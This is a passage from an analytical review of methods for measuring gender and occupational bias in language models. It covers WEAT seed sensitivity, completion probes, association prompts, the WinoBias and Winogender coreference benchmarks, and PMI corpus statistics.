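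Several properties of the seeds contribute to this instability, including how distinct the two sets are. The researchers ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction that separates a pair of sets, then measured how far apart the sets landed on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Wikipedia embeddings, a pair of gender sets with words such as "sister", "aunt", "brother" and "uncle" scored 0.909, while another pair, with words such as "countrywoman" and "manservant", scored only 0.375. Two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and White Americans scored 0.050. Both lists included "Harris" and "Robinson", which helps explain the low score. In artificially generated sets, the more similar two sets were, the less well a single direction tended to capture the difference between them (correlation −0.67).

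Antoniak and Mimno cite Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019), who showed that WEAT also needs its paired seeds to occur about equally often in the training text, and that someone could choose seeds to get a particular result. The frequency requirement is hard to meet in studies of names or minority groups, where the words are often rare. Caliskan and colleagues had to delete some African American names from their tests because the names were too rare in GloVe's training text.

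Another embedding method matches each female word with a male one and looks for a direction that the pairs share, so its results depend on the pairing. With the intended pairs, such as "she" and "he", the *New York Times* embeddings had one dominant gender direction, but shuffling the pairs removed it. For social class, shuffled pairs gave a clearer direction than sensible ones such as "richest" and "poorest". WEAT avoids this problem because it averages over each word list, so the order of the words makes no difference.

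In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt and colleagues repeated the analysis and reproduced most of the results. A few results differed slightly, without affecting the general conclusion.

Neither study measured how much the result of an occupational WEAT changes with the choice of gender words. The seed comparisons used unpleasant words or the pair "good" and "bad", and most of the embeddings were trained on fairly small corpora, which give noisier results. Antoniak and Mimno did, however, find similar variation in a large Google News embedding. Caliskan and colleagues (2017) tested the same European American and African American names with two different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. In GloVe, the effect size was 1.50 with one list and 1.28 with the other; in word2vec, it was 1.24 and 0.72. The direction of the association stayed the same, but the effect size in word2vec fell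 by about 40%.

Kirk and colleagues were right that WEAT results can vary heavily with the choice of seed words. A permutation test does not address this, since it only reshuffles the words the researcher has already chosen.

### Seed words in completion prompts

Antoniak and Mimno state that every bias measure they reviewed relies on seed terms, including PMI, which requires someone to choose which words to count together. Their review doesn't cover sentence completion. The "generative models" on their list are statistical models with hidden variables, not systems that continue a text.

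Completion prompts also contain seed words. In "The woman works as a", the identity term "woman" stands for a whole group, as it does in a WEAT list. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) uses six sentence templates about work with 11 male and 11 female terms. Seven of the terms in each list also appear in the gender lists that Caliskan and colleagues used.

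The GPT-2 study was more exposed to seed choice than WEAT because Kirk and colleagues' main template used only one term for each gender. Caliskan and colleagues averaged over eight, which limited the influence of an odd association with any one of them. If GPT-2's training text used "woman" in different kinds of sentence from "lady", "girl" or "she", Kirk and colleagues' main results cannot separate the effect of gender from the effect of that word. The choice of term did affect their results, since the gap in variety between men's and women's jobs largely vanished when they used first names.

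DeepMind found the same problem when it tested its language model Gopher for links between gender and jobs. The measured bias depended on both the gender words and the template. Even replacing "was" with "is" in the template changed the trends.

The words around the seeds can have a large effect too. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, compared the probabilities of male and female words after openings such as "The detective was a". The average log ratio of female to male was −1.11. If the logarithm is the natural one, male words were typically about three times as likely. Adding "competent" before each job changed the average to −2.14, which makes male words about 8.5 times as likely. Adding "incompetent" instead gave −1.15, close to the neutral version. This test also needed more seeds than the GPT-2 study, because the researchers had to supply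 both the jobs and the gender words.

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for pronouns and names in sentences about jobs. The prompting method influenced the gender balance more than the choice of model did.

The remaining difference is that sampled completions don't require a list of jobs written in advance if the prompt names a group and the model supplies the job, so unexpected jobs such as "prostitute" can turn up. Tests in which the prompt names the job and the model supplies the gender, such as the GPT-3 test, lack this advantage.

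Embedding tests can also be run without a list of jobs, because the formula s(w, A, B) works for any word in the vocabulary. A researcher can score every word against the gender terms and find those with the strongest associations. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) did this in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, using a version called the Single-Category Word Embedding Association Test. They compared the frequencies, parts of speech and topics of words associated with men and with women. A study of jobs could score the whole vocabulary in the same way and then pick out the job titles.

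An embedding score does not show how often a model would mention a job. "Abbess" may lie very close to the female terms, but a model that almost never writes the word does little to stereotype women with it. Sampled completions do measure frequency. In GPT-2's completions, for example, 14% of women were waitresses. This is a stronger argument for using completions than WEAT's dependence on seed words, because no choice of seeds would let WEAT measure frequency.

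### Do WEAT scores predict anything?

Another objection to WEAT is that its scores may be only weakly related to how a system behaves. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, using coreference in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

The researchers trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, then made them more or less biased. They either removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fitted or defied stereotypes, or moved pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. For each version, they calculated WEAT scores, trained a system on top of the embedding, and checked whether the system made more errors for one group than for another. If WEAT predicted bias in applications, its scores would rise and fall with the gaps in accuracy between groups.

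Across hundreds of trained models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable relationship between WEAT scores and bias in downstream tasks. In most conditions the correlation was absent or negative. The main exception was coreference with word2vec, which showed a moderate positive correlation. They had expected the clearest link in coreference, because the WEAT lists and the coreference sentences both use common words about careers. But with fastText, which builds each word partly from fragments of its spelling, even coreference showed no significant correlation.

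The exception matters more for occupational bias than the paper's title suggests, because coreference was the only task that involved jobs. But the relationship held for one embedding and failed for a similar one, so it is a poor basis for judging an untested model. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend measuring bias in the application itself, though they still regard WEAT as a good way to describe bias in human texts.

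Both tasks in their study were classification tasks, in which a system chooses from fixed answers instead of writing text. The results therefore do not show whether WEAT scores predict the jobs that a language model names.

### Words whose numbers depend on the sentence

WEAT also requires each word to have a single list of numbers. This is true of GloVe and word2vec, but inside GPT-2 and its successors the numbers for a word depend on the text around it and change from one layer to the next. "Nurse" has different numbers in "The ward hired a nurse" and "The diver filmed a nurse shark". To apply WEAT to such a model, a researcher has to choose sentences and a layer as well as seed words.

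The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT; May et al., 2019) puts each seed word into a plain sentence such as "This is a nurse" and compares the embeddings of whole sentences. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT; Guo and Caliskan, 2021) instead collects many real sentences containing each seed word. It calculates the effect size for many random selections of these sentences and pools the results, which shows how much the bias varies with context.

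In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), Kurita and colleagues replaced WEAT's cosines with probabilities. They put the WEAT seed words into templates such as "[target] likes [attribute]" and calculated a bias score from the model's log probabilities. This method is close to a completion probe with a fixed list of answers.

These methods require all the choices that WEAT does, plus others. SEAT and the probability test both need a template, so they are sensitive to wording, as completion prompts are. Seed words may also behave differently in contextual embeddings. Antoniak and Mimno cite Sedoc and Ungar (2019), who found that names and pronouns can pick out different directions in these embeddings, and that the direction sometimes reflects age instead of gender.

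Embedding tests also require a model's internal vectors, which companies that sell access to the model often keep private. Outside researchers can then test only what the model writes.

### Word associations without embeddings

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, moved the association test into the prompt. They gave a model a list of words in random order and asked it to write one of two names or group labels after each. For gender and careers, the names might be Julia and Ben, and the list might mix words about weddings with words about offices. The bias score is

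bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no association. It is 1 if the model gives Julia all the wedding words and Ben all the office words.

The team tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. All eight had been through post-training, and GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on standard tests. For example, on 98% of questions about people that lacked the information needed for an answer, GPT-4 correctly replied that it couldn't tell. Yet in the association test, the models as a group showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. They linked women's names and roles with home and the humanities.

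A second test measured bias in the model's decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to give management to Ben. In a similar test about hiring, it was more likely to recommend a White candidate for an executive job and a Black candidate for a secretarial one. It showed less bias when asked a yes-or-no question about only one person.

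Bai and colleagues also compared their association prompts with embeddings, using two OpenAI embedding models as substitutes for GPT-4's own embeddings, which are private. The correlation between the two bias measures was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype, so the embeddings were much more informative about broad patterns than about a single answer. The association prompts also predicted the decisions better than the embeddings did. A one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%.

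That figure probably overstates how well the test would predict decisions in ordinary use. To calculate it, the researchers put both tasks in one prompt, so GPT-4 had already paired the names with the words before it made the decisions. After it wrote "Ben" next to "management", its decisions may have just stayed consistent with that pairing. The decisions also closely mirrored the word lists, which the researchers say limits realism.

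The sorting task gives the model two names and a list of words, and gender is almost the only thing it could use to match them. A model that has learned the stereotype but would never apply it to a job applicant might still score 1. Bai and colleagues accept part of this point. They do not aim for a score of zero, because a model must have learned stereotypes to recognise them, and they propose the test as a first sign of where to look for problems.

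Other researchers have found similar results with later models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of medical uses, reports an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 trials, with 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly but mostly matched negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". The models named in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the newest ones.

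The association prompts don't require access to a model's internal numbers, but like WEAT they depend on seed words, because the researcher still writes the lists on both sides. Bai and colleagues added synonyms and varied the prompts to make the results more robust, but left open how much the score would change if, say, "man" were replaced with "boy".

### Looking inside the model again

Some researchers have returned to internal measures with newer tools. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied how three small open models represent a user's expertise. They wrote one set of sentences that an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another set that a novice might say. They averaged each model's internal numbers for each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction inside the model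 that should correspond to expertise, and a new prompt's position along it gives an expertise score.

Unlike Caliskan and colleagues, the researchers could test whether this direction affects the model's behavior. They added it to the model's activations as it ran, a technique called steering. The answers became more complex, as one would expect if the model were writing for an expert. In a hiring task with 111 CVs, steering also changed how often the model recommended a candidate. For Gemma-2-2B, the rate rose from 49.6% to 74.6% when they added the direction and fell to 24.8% when they subtracted it. A WEAT score, by contrast, measures a correlation between words and doesn't show whether the model uses it.

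The researchers then had the models answer 100 questions for each of 20 occupations, adding a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman". They compared the expertise score with the reading level of the answer. Reading level hardly changed with gender or race, while the expertise score varied more. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave higher scores to users who said they were White or Black than to those who said they were Hispanic or Asian. Income affected both measures.

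Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases inside a model. Their evidence on gender and race is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The caption of their main chart reports no significant differences for either, although they did find significant differences within some occupations. In the hiring task, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score does not always mean what its name implies.

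Unlike the GPT-2 study, which counts the jobs a model gives to women and men, this study measures how a model represents a user's competence. If its main finding holds up in larger models, a completion probe could return equal results for two groups that the model still represents differently. However, the expertise direction also depends on its seeds, which are expert and novice sentences that the researchers wrote by hand.

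## Coreference benchmarks and their ambiguous test sentences

Kirk and colleagues rely on *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* for their third premise, that coreference benchmarks are ambiguous. In that paper, Blodgett and colleagues found faults in many of the test sentences, but few of those sentences had an unclear answer. The paper's more serious criticisms also apply to completion probes.

### From a pronoun to a bias score

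Coreference resolution is the task of working out which phrases in a text refer to the same person or thing. Pronouns make this hard because grammar often allows more than one reading. In "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell which one "it" means. Sentence pairs like this are called Winograd schemas.

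Two teams independently adapted the format to measure gender bias. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) built WinoBias, and Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) built Winogender. Both papers are titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*.

WinoBias has 3,160 sentences, each about two people identified only by their jobs, which come from a list of 40. Zhao and colleagues counted a job as stereotypically female if women held the majority of those jobs in US labour statistics. In one type of sentence, grammar alone determines whom the pronoun refers to. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" cannot refer to the secretary. The other type requires knowledge of the world, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients".

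Someone with too many clients has a reason to hire help, so "he" refers to the physician. "She" would refer to the physician for the same reason, but that answer would go against the stereotype, because in the WinoBias figures 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries are women.

| Pronoun | Answer from the context | Answer from the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| he | physician | physician |
| she | physician | secretary |

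Only the version with "she" can show whether a system uses the context or the stereotype. According to *The Knowref Coreference Corpus* (2018), the systems of the time failed to capture the relation between "hired" and "was overwhelmed", the relevant clue here.

One wrong answer doesn't show bias, since a system might simply pick the nearest noun. The benchmark therefore compares accuracy over many sentences, with equal numbers of correct answers for each job. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gives the usual formula:

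bias score = accuracy on stereotypical versions − accuracy on anti-stereotypical versions

The gap in accuracy between the two halves has to be read alongside the average accuracy. A system that always follows the context gets 100% on both halves, so its gap is zero. A system that guesses at random gets about 50% on both, so its gap is also close to zero. One that always follows the stereotype gets 100% on the stereotypical half and 0% on the other.

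Zhao and colleagues tested a rule-based system, a statistical one and a neural network. They reported F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of correct links it finds. On sentences that need world knowledge, the neural network scored 76.0 on the stereotypical versions and 49.4 on the others. On sentences that grammar can resolve, it scored 88.7 and 75.2. The average gap across the three systems was 21.1 points. When they retrained the network on both the original text and a gender-swapped copy, and replaced its word embeddings with less biased ones, its gap fell to 1.1 points on the first type of sentence and 2.1 on the second.

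The WinoBias sentences are deliberately difficult. Swapping the genders in a standard collection of ordinary text barely changed the neural network's score (66.4 before, 65.9 after), so a large gap on WinoBias shows what a system does when other clues are weak.

### Winogender and the job statistics

Each Winogender sentence mentions a worker, identified by job, and one other person, such as a customer or a passenger. For each of 60 jobs, Rudinger and colleagues wrote two templates, one in which the pronoun refers to the worker and one in which it refers to the other person. In one pair, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late" (the paramedic) or "even though she was already dead" (the passenger). Each template also has a version that calls the other person "someone", and each version comes with "she", "he" and "they", which makes 720 sentences.

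The researchers checked the answers by giving every sentence to ten online workers. Of the 7,200 responses, 94.9% matched the intended answer, and the majority matched it on all but two of the 720 sentences, both of which used "they".

Rudinger and colleagues' simplest measure of bias was how often a system changed its answer when "he" was replaced with "she". A rule-based system did so for 68% of the sentence pairs, a statistical system for 28% and a neural system for 13%. Because the correct answer is the same for both pronouns, this measure can be calculated without workforce figures.

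For each job, the researchers took the percentage of female pronouns that a system linked to the job and subtracted the percentage of male pronouns, giving a score from −100 to 100. The correlation between this score and women's actual share of the job was 0.55 for the rule-based system and 0.31 for each of the other two. The systems did worse on "gotcha" sentences, in which the right answer goes against the job statistics. With female pronouns, the neural system got 36.7% of these right, compared with 50.8% of the rest.

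Systems that have to choose one answer can turn a moderate imbalance into an absolute one. Official figures showed that 38.5% of managers were women, but only about 5% of mentions of managers were female in a large collection of web news that the systems drew on. None of the three systems linked a female pronoun to a manager.

Both teams warn that although failing their tests shows that a system has a gender bias, a system that passes may still have one that these sentences don't reveal.

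### What Blodgett and colleagues found

Blodgett and colleagues examined WinoBias, Winogender and two benchmarks that compare the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped and other sentences. Four of the researchers independently read tests from all four benchmarks and noted apparent faults. They then discussed their notes and merged them into a codebook of pitfalls, from typing errors to comparisons that make no sense. Finally, they labelled all 120 Winogender templates and a random sample of 100 tests from each of the other three benchmarks.

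| Test sentences | Pairs free of all pitfalls | Pairs with no pitfalls beyond basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, grammar gives the answer | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, world knowledge gives the answer | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

"Basic errors" covers spelling, missing words, inconsistent phrasing and wrong answer keys. These results are poor, but the other two benchmarks were much worse, with 0% to 6% of pairs free of pitfalls.

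The codebook entry "incorrect or ambiguous label" is closest to what Kirk and colleagues seem to mean by ambiguity. One example from WinoBias is "The supervisor berated the accountant for his poor behavior". Most readers would say that the accountant behaved badly, but in the answer key "his" refers to the supervisor. In a companion sentence, the supervisor berates the accountant for failure to adhere to "her protocol". The protocol is presumably the supervisor's, but in the answer key it is the accountant's. Someone seems to have swapped the two answers.

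An error like this has little effect on the bias score. A system that reads the first sentence sensibly will lose a mark on both the "his" and "her" versions, so its average accuracy falls but the gap between the two halves stays the same.

Such labels are also rare. An in-house editor went through the same samples and counted each pitfall separately. The editor found one test with a wrong or unclear label among about 100 from WinoBias, and none in Winogender. The most common fault in WinoBias was unnatural text (28 cases), followed by grammar (12), implausible situations (10) and faulty sentence structure (8). The physician sentence may be an example of unnatural text, since physicians normally have patients, not clients.

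The editor's counts cast some doubt on the figure for Winogender. They total only seven faults, so at most seven of the 120 templates had one, whereas the four researchers had found a pitfall in about 50. The editor's list leaves out three of the codebook's categories, which may explain part of the difference. Blodgett and colleagues also say the counts are probably too low, because noticing a pitfall depends on how much it stands out. Still, the 58% depends heavily on who reads the sentences. The two sets of results are compatible for WinoBias.

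Kirk and colleagues write of "frequent ambiguities and unstated assumptions". Every word but "frequent" comes from the abstract of *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, which uses the phrase to describe how the four benchmarks define and measure stereotyping. If Kirk and colleagues meant that the test sentences often lack a clear answer, the evidence they cite doesn't support it.

### Faults of wording and faults of concept

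Editing can fix many of these flaws. In one WinoBias sentence, a tailor gives a farmer a sweater and asks "to put it on". The sentence is missing the pronoun being tested, and adding "him" would fix it. Most stilted or implausible sentences need only a rewrite, although Blodgett and colleagues class them as more than basic errors.

Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) made this sort of repair to Winogender in *WinoPron*. They found typing errors and template pairs that differed before the pronoun, which could reveal the answer. They also found an uneven mix of pronoun forms, with 89 of the 120 templates using forms like "he" and "she", 27 using "his" and "her", and only four using "him" and "her" as objects. Their new set has 120 templates for each form and adds "xe", a recently coined gender-neutral pronoun.

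The work was slow because unambiguous sentences are hard to write. If a doctor and a patient discuss "his diagnosis", the phrase could mean the diagnosis the doctor made or the one the patient received. The researchers threw out such templates and started again. An independent annotator then judged that 98.2% of the finished sentences had a single correct answer.

Every system tested did worse on the new set, by about 10 F1 points on average. The largest version of FLAN-T5, a Google model whose training included coreference tasks, fell from 97.5 to 88.8. Some of the drop comes from the added pronoun forms, which are harder, so it doesn't measure the effect of the original faults alone. Despite its high average, the same model was inconsistent, getting all four pronouns right on only 43.9% of the templates.

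Gautam and colleagues also tried to separate bias from inability. They counted an error as bias only if the system solves both templates in a pair with one pronoun but fails on the same pair with another.

Conceptual faults are harder to repair because they concern what the test is meant to measure. WinoBias bases an occupation's stereotype on which gender holds most of the jobs, so "salesperson", at 48% female, counts as a male job and "editor", at 52%, as a female one. A sentence about those two has the same weight as one about a carpenter (2%) and a secretary (95%), although hardly anyone would recognise a stereotype in the first. Blodgett and colleagues make the related criticisms that all four benchmarks give every test equal weight however harmful the stereotype is, rarely come with an analysis of which stereotypes they cover, and apply American categories to models trained on English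 text from all over the world.

They also complain that benchmarks don't make clear how a model should behave. This complaint applies less to WinoBias and Winogender, which both use equal accuracy as the standard, than to the other two.

### Completion probes have the same conceptual faults

A completion probe has no answer key, so it can't contain a wrong label. But it still needs a standard for results such as the share of women among plumbers, and Kirk and colleagues left open what that standard should be. This is an unclear expectation about correct behaviour by the test that Blogett and colleagues apply to benchmarks, and it matters more for completion probes than for WinoBias.

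Two other entries in the codebook closely fit the GPT-2 study. The first is that writers seldom name a dominant group. People write "the gay man" more readily than "the straight man", so a pair of sentences using both compares a normal phrase with an odd one. Kirk and colleagues' prompts include "The straight man works as a" and "The White man works as a". The second is the use of first names to stand for a social group. Just over half of the study's completions come from prompts that use first names this way.

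Unlike completion probes, coreference tests can also reveal errors without labour statistics. If a sentence says that a physician hired a secretary because she was overwhelmed, a system that takes "she" to mean the secretary is wrong, whatever the share of physicians who are women. WinoBias does use labour statistics to sort its sentences into stereotypical and anti-stereotypical halves. Rudinger and colleagues counted how often the answer changes with the pronoun, a measure that needs no labour statistics.

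Researchers often give up this advantage when they adapt the sentences for language models. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) uses Winogender sentences with the pronoun removed, such as "The nurse notified the patient that _ shift would be ending in an hour". The model has to fill the gap, and either pronoun is acceptable. The score is the correlation between the model's probability of a female pronoun and women's share of the occupation. In one condition, the prompt specifies what percentage of the time the model should use each pronoun to match official figures. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) points out that the original Winogender sentences don't contain enough information to determine a masked pronoun, so it adds versions with "man" or "woman" that do.

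Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) moved further from the original task in *The Confidence Trap*. They ran both benchmarks on six small open models and checked whether each model's preferred pronoun matched the one that annotators considered stereotypical. On WinoBias, agreement ranged from 0.51 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.69 for GPT-J-6B. But they calculated the pronoun's probability from the words before it, which makes the method much closer to a completion probe than to a coreference test. In the physician sentence, those words are "The physician hired the secretary because", and the clue about the clients comes later. The model cannot resolve the pronoun without that clue, so the result shows which gender the model treats as more likely to come next.

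### Sentences without a right answer

*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) uses deliberately ambiguous sentences in which the pronoun could refer to either person, such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift". Each sentence has four versions, with the two jobs in either order and with "he" or "she". A model that always picks the first person mentioned will choose the doctor in half the versions and the nurse in the other half, whatever the pronoun. A model that associates lateness more with nurses than with doctors will choose the nurse every time. Only a model that uses gender will choose the nurse for "she" and the doctor for "he".

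Kotek and colleagues gave 60 such sentences to four language models released in 2023, three times each. The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose a stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose a stereotypically male one when it was "he". They mentioned the ambiguity only 5% of the time. When the researchers asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person, three of the four models usually answered that it could.

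The models could ignore the stereotype when names indicated gender. In sentences such as "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", they matched the pronoun to the name in 97% to 99% of cases. Their explanations were less reliable. In otherwise identical sentences, one model chose the professor for "he" and the teaching assistant for "she", but gave the same explanation both times, that it had picked the closest noun.

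The sentences, like GPT-2's completions, showed a narrower range of jobs for women, with eleven jobs mostly reserved for "he" and seven for "she". However, the difference is small, and both sets of jobs came from the researchers' own list.

The drawback of this design is that researchers must again decide what standard to judge the model by. Kotek and colleagues think a model should say that the sentence is ambiguous. Someone else might say that guessing "nurse" for "she" is reasonable, since most nurses are women. If 90% of nurses and 38% of physicians are women, as in the WinoBias figures, and either person is equally likely to be late, the chance that "she" is the nurse is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.38), or about 70%. A model that always gives its best guess would then choose the nurse every time. To tell a stereotype from a sensible guess, a researcher needs the labour-market baseline again, or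 has to insist that the model shouldn't guess.

People don't always agree on which sentences are ambiguous. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) says it uses only ambiguous sentences, and it adds "Unknown" to the possible answers. One of its examples is "The laborer eats more than the receptionist as she is on a diet". People on a diet usually eat less, so "she" probably refers to the receptionist. That answer would be correct under the rules of WinoBias, but this study may count it as a sign of bias. Kirk and colleagues' complaint is fair here, although the problem lies more in how researchers use the sentence than in the sentence itself.

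### Larger models and leaked test sentences

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on Winogender in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The largest version scored highest, with 64.17% correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. On sentences whose answer was the job, it did better with female pronouns (81.7%) than with male ones (76.7%), while most of the smaller versions did better with male pronouns. Because its overall score was so much lower than these figures, the largest version probably did far worse when the answer was the other person, which suggests that it tended to pick the job regardless of the correct answer. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that accuracy rose with size in the Gopher models but remained considerably lower on "gotcha" sentences.

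Kotek and colleagues cite Kapoor and Narayanan's WinoBias test of two later models. GPT-3.5 got 34% of the anti-stereotypical questions wrong and 12% of the stereotypical ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 26% and 8%. GPT-4 was less biased as measured by the gap between the two error rates, which shrank from 22 points to 18, but more biased as measured by their ratio, which grew from 2.8 to 3.2.

Both models had probably seen the test sentences in training, because WinoBias is on a public website. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about Winogender. Outsiders can rarely check whether a model has seen a test. *WinoWhat* (2025), which paraphrases a related test called WinoGrande, explains that the main method of checking looks for matching strings of words, so it requires the full training data and can miss rephrased copies. It cites earlier work which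 found that accuracy on such tests falls significantly when researchers reduce the overlap with the training data.

A model that has memorised the answers will do well on both halves of WinoBias, and its bias score will approach zero. A good result on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased, though a bad result is still informative. GPT-4's error rate of 26% shows that any memorising was far from complete. Completion probes are less vulnerable to this problem because they have no answers to memorise, although a developer could still train a model to give good responses to a well-known prompt.

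The tests become less informative as models improve, even without a leak. *Generalizing Fairness to Generative Language Models via Reformulation of Non-discrimination Criteria* (2024) points out that coreference can reveal bias only while systems are imperfect at it. FLAN-T5's score of 97.5 on the original Winogender left little room for a gap between the two halves. A model could still have learned the stereotype without using it when the sentence contains a clear clue.

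Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found this pattern in newer models, including Qwen3.6 and OpenAI's open-weight OSS-120B. Their tests include BBQ, a set of questions covering many stereotypes besides those about jobs, but not WinoBias or Winogender. The models generally gave the right answer when the context contained it, but leaned towards the stereotype when it didn't and they had to choose between two people. On BBQ's gender questions, Qwen3.6 chose the stereotypical answer about 67% of the time and OSS-120B about 62%. Qwen3.6 showed almost no bias when asked about one person at a time.

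The models chose a person less often when they were offered a neutral answer such as "Unknown". The choices they did make were still heavily skewed, and those their output described as random were not random. Counting every neutral answer as fair would hide this. A study would need to report both how often the model gave a neutral answer and how balanced its other choices were.

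## Corpus statistics and the confound of a pre-generated corpus

Kirk and colleagues' last objection is that corpus statistics such as pointwise mutual information (PMI) need a pre-generated corpus, which would confound generation with measurement. But a completion probe also generates text from templates and counts the words in it, and a simple comparison of PMI scores gives the same number as a comparison of completion rates. The advantage of a completion probe is that the researcher decides whom each sentence is about.

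### How PMI works

As a formula, the PMI of two words is

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

In the running example, the job appears in 140 of 1,000 completions about women and 10 of 1,000 about men. The job and a woman therefore occur together in 140 of 2,000 completions, or 7%. The job appears in 7.5% of all completions and a woman in 50%, so if the two were independent, they would occur together in 3.75%. The PMI is ln(0.07 / 0.0375), or 0.62.

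PMI measures the strength of a link but does not account for the amount of evidence for it. If another job appeared only once in the 2,000 completions, in a sentence about a woman, its PMI with "woman" would be ln 2, or 0.69, which is higher than the score for the job with 140 mentions.

Researchers therefore often add a likelihood-ratio test. It starts from four counts, which here are the women with and without the job (140 and 860) and the men with and without it (10 and 990). If job and gender were unrelated, the expected counts would be 75, 925, 75 and 925. The test asks how much less probable the observed counts are under that assumption than under one that gives each combination its own probability. If Λ is the ratio of the two probabilities, then

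−2 ln Λ = 2 × the sum, over the four cells, of observed × ln(observed / expected)

When there is no real link, this number exceeds 10.8 only about once in a thousand tests. The running example scores about 144, and the job with a single mention scores 1.4.

### What crowdworkers wrote about women and men

Kirk and colleagues cite *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences* (Rudinger, May and Van Durme, 2017) for this method. That study used PMI and the likelihood-ratio test to look for stereotypes in sentences that people had written, not in language models' output. The paper's printed formula for the likelihood-ratio test has sums where there should be products. Rudinger and May correct this on the page that hosts their code, and the code and results used the right formula.

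The sentences came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs for training systems to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Crowdworkers read the caption of a photo, without seeing the photo, and wrote a new caption that had to be definitely true, possibly true or definitely false, depending on the instruction.

Stereotypes could enter such a corpus through the original captions or through what the workers added. Rudinger and colleagues mainly wanted to detect the workers' contribution, which they call elicitation bias. They therefore calculated PMI between a word in the original caption, such as "woman", and a word in the worker's sentence. They left out pairs that occurred together fewer than five times and tightened the significance threshold to account for the large number of tests.

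"Hairdresser" had the highest PMI with "woman", and "receptionist" was also in the top five. For "men", the top five included "supervisors" and "contractors". In the sentences that only had to be possibly true, the top ten for "women" included "actresses", "nuns" and "strippers", and the top ten for "men" included "lumberjacks", "roofers" and "engineers". The links for "hairdresser", "actresses", "nuns" and "engineers" passed the likelihood-ratio test, but those for "receptionist", "strippers", "lumberjacks" and "roofers" did not.

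PMI favours rare words, so these rankings don't show which jobs the workers named most often. The top five for "women" even include the misspelling "wemon". A completion count instead puts the most frequent jobs first.

Gender stereotypes seemed especially strong when workers were asked to write sentences that were possibly true. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that this instruction encourages stereotypes because workers have to invent a plausible detail and can draw on a stereotype to do so. Given a caption about an adult with red boots and a purse walking down a street, one worker described the person as a prostitute looking for clients.

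The explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is a comparison of word lists, which doesn't measure how much stronger the stereotypes were. PMI also cannot fully separate the workers' contribution from the captions'. If the photos show more women than men cutting hair, a worker who reads "A woman is cutting a man's hair" can reasonably write "hairdresser", and the PMI between "woman" and "hairdresser" will rise without any stereotyping by the worker. Rudinger and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources overlap.

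There is firmer evidence that the task shaped the text in other ways. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) used PMI to find words that reveal which instruction a worker was following. One was "outdoors", which also appears in the example given to the workers. A classifier could label about two thirds of SNLI correctly from such cues.

### The argument in steps

Kirk and colleagues make their objection in one sentence. Spelled out, it seems to run as follows.

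1. PMI describes whatever text the researcher counts.
2. Text written by people reflects those people and the task they were set, so it cannot show what GPT-2 associates with women.
3. To study GPT-2, the researcher needs text that GPT-2 wrote, and the practical way to get it is to prompt the model with templates.
4. The words in that text depend on the templates as well as on GPT-2's associations, so a PMI score mixes the two.

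The first two steps are right, and SNLI illustrates them well. But the third step describes completion probes, including Kirk and colleagues' own. If the words "works as a" steer GPT-2 towards service jobs, its 14% rate of waitresses includes that effect, whether or not anyone calculates PMI.

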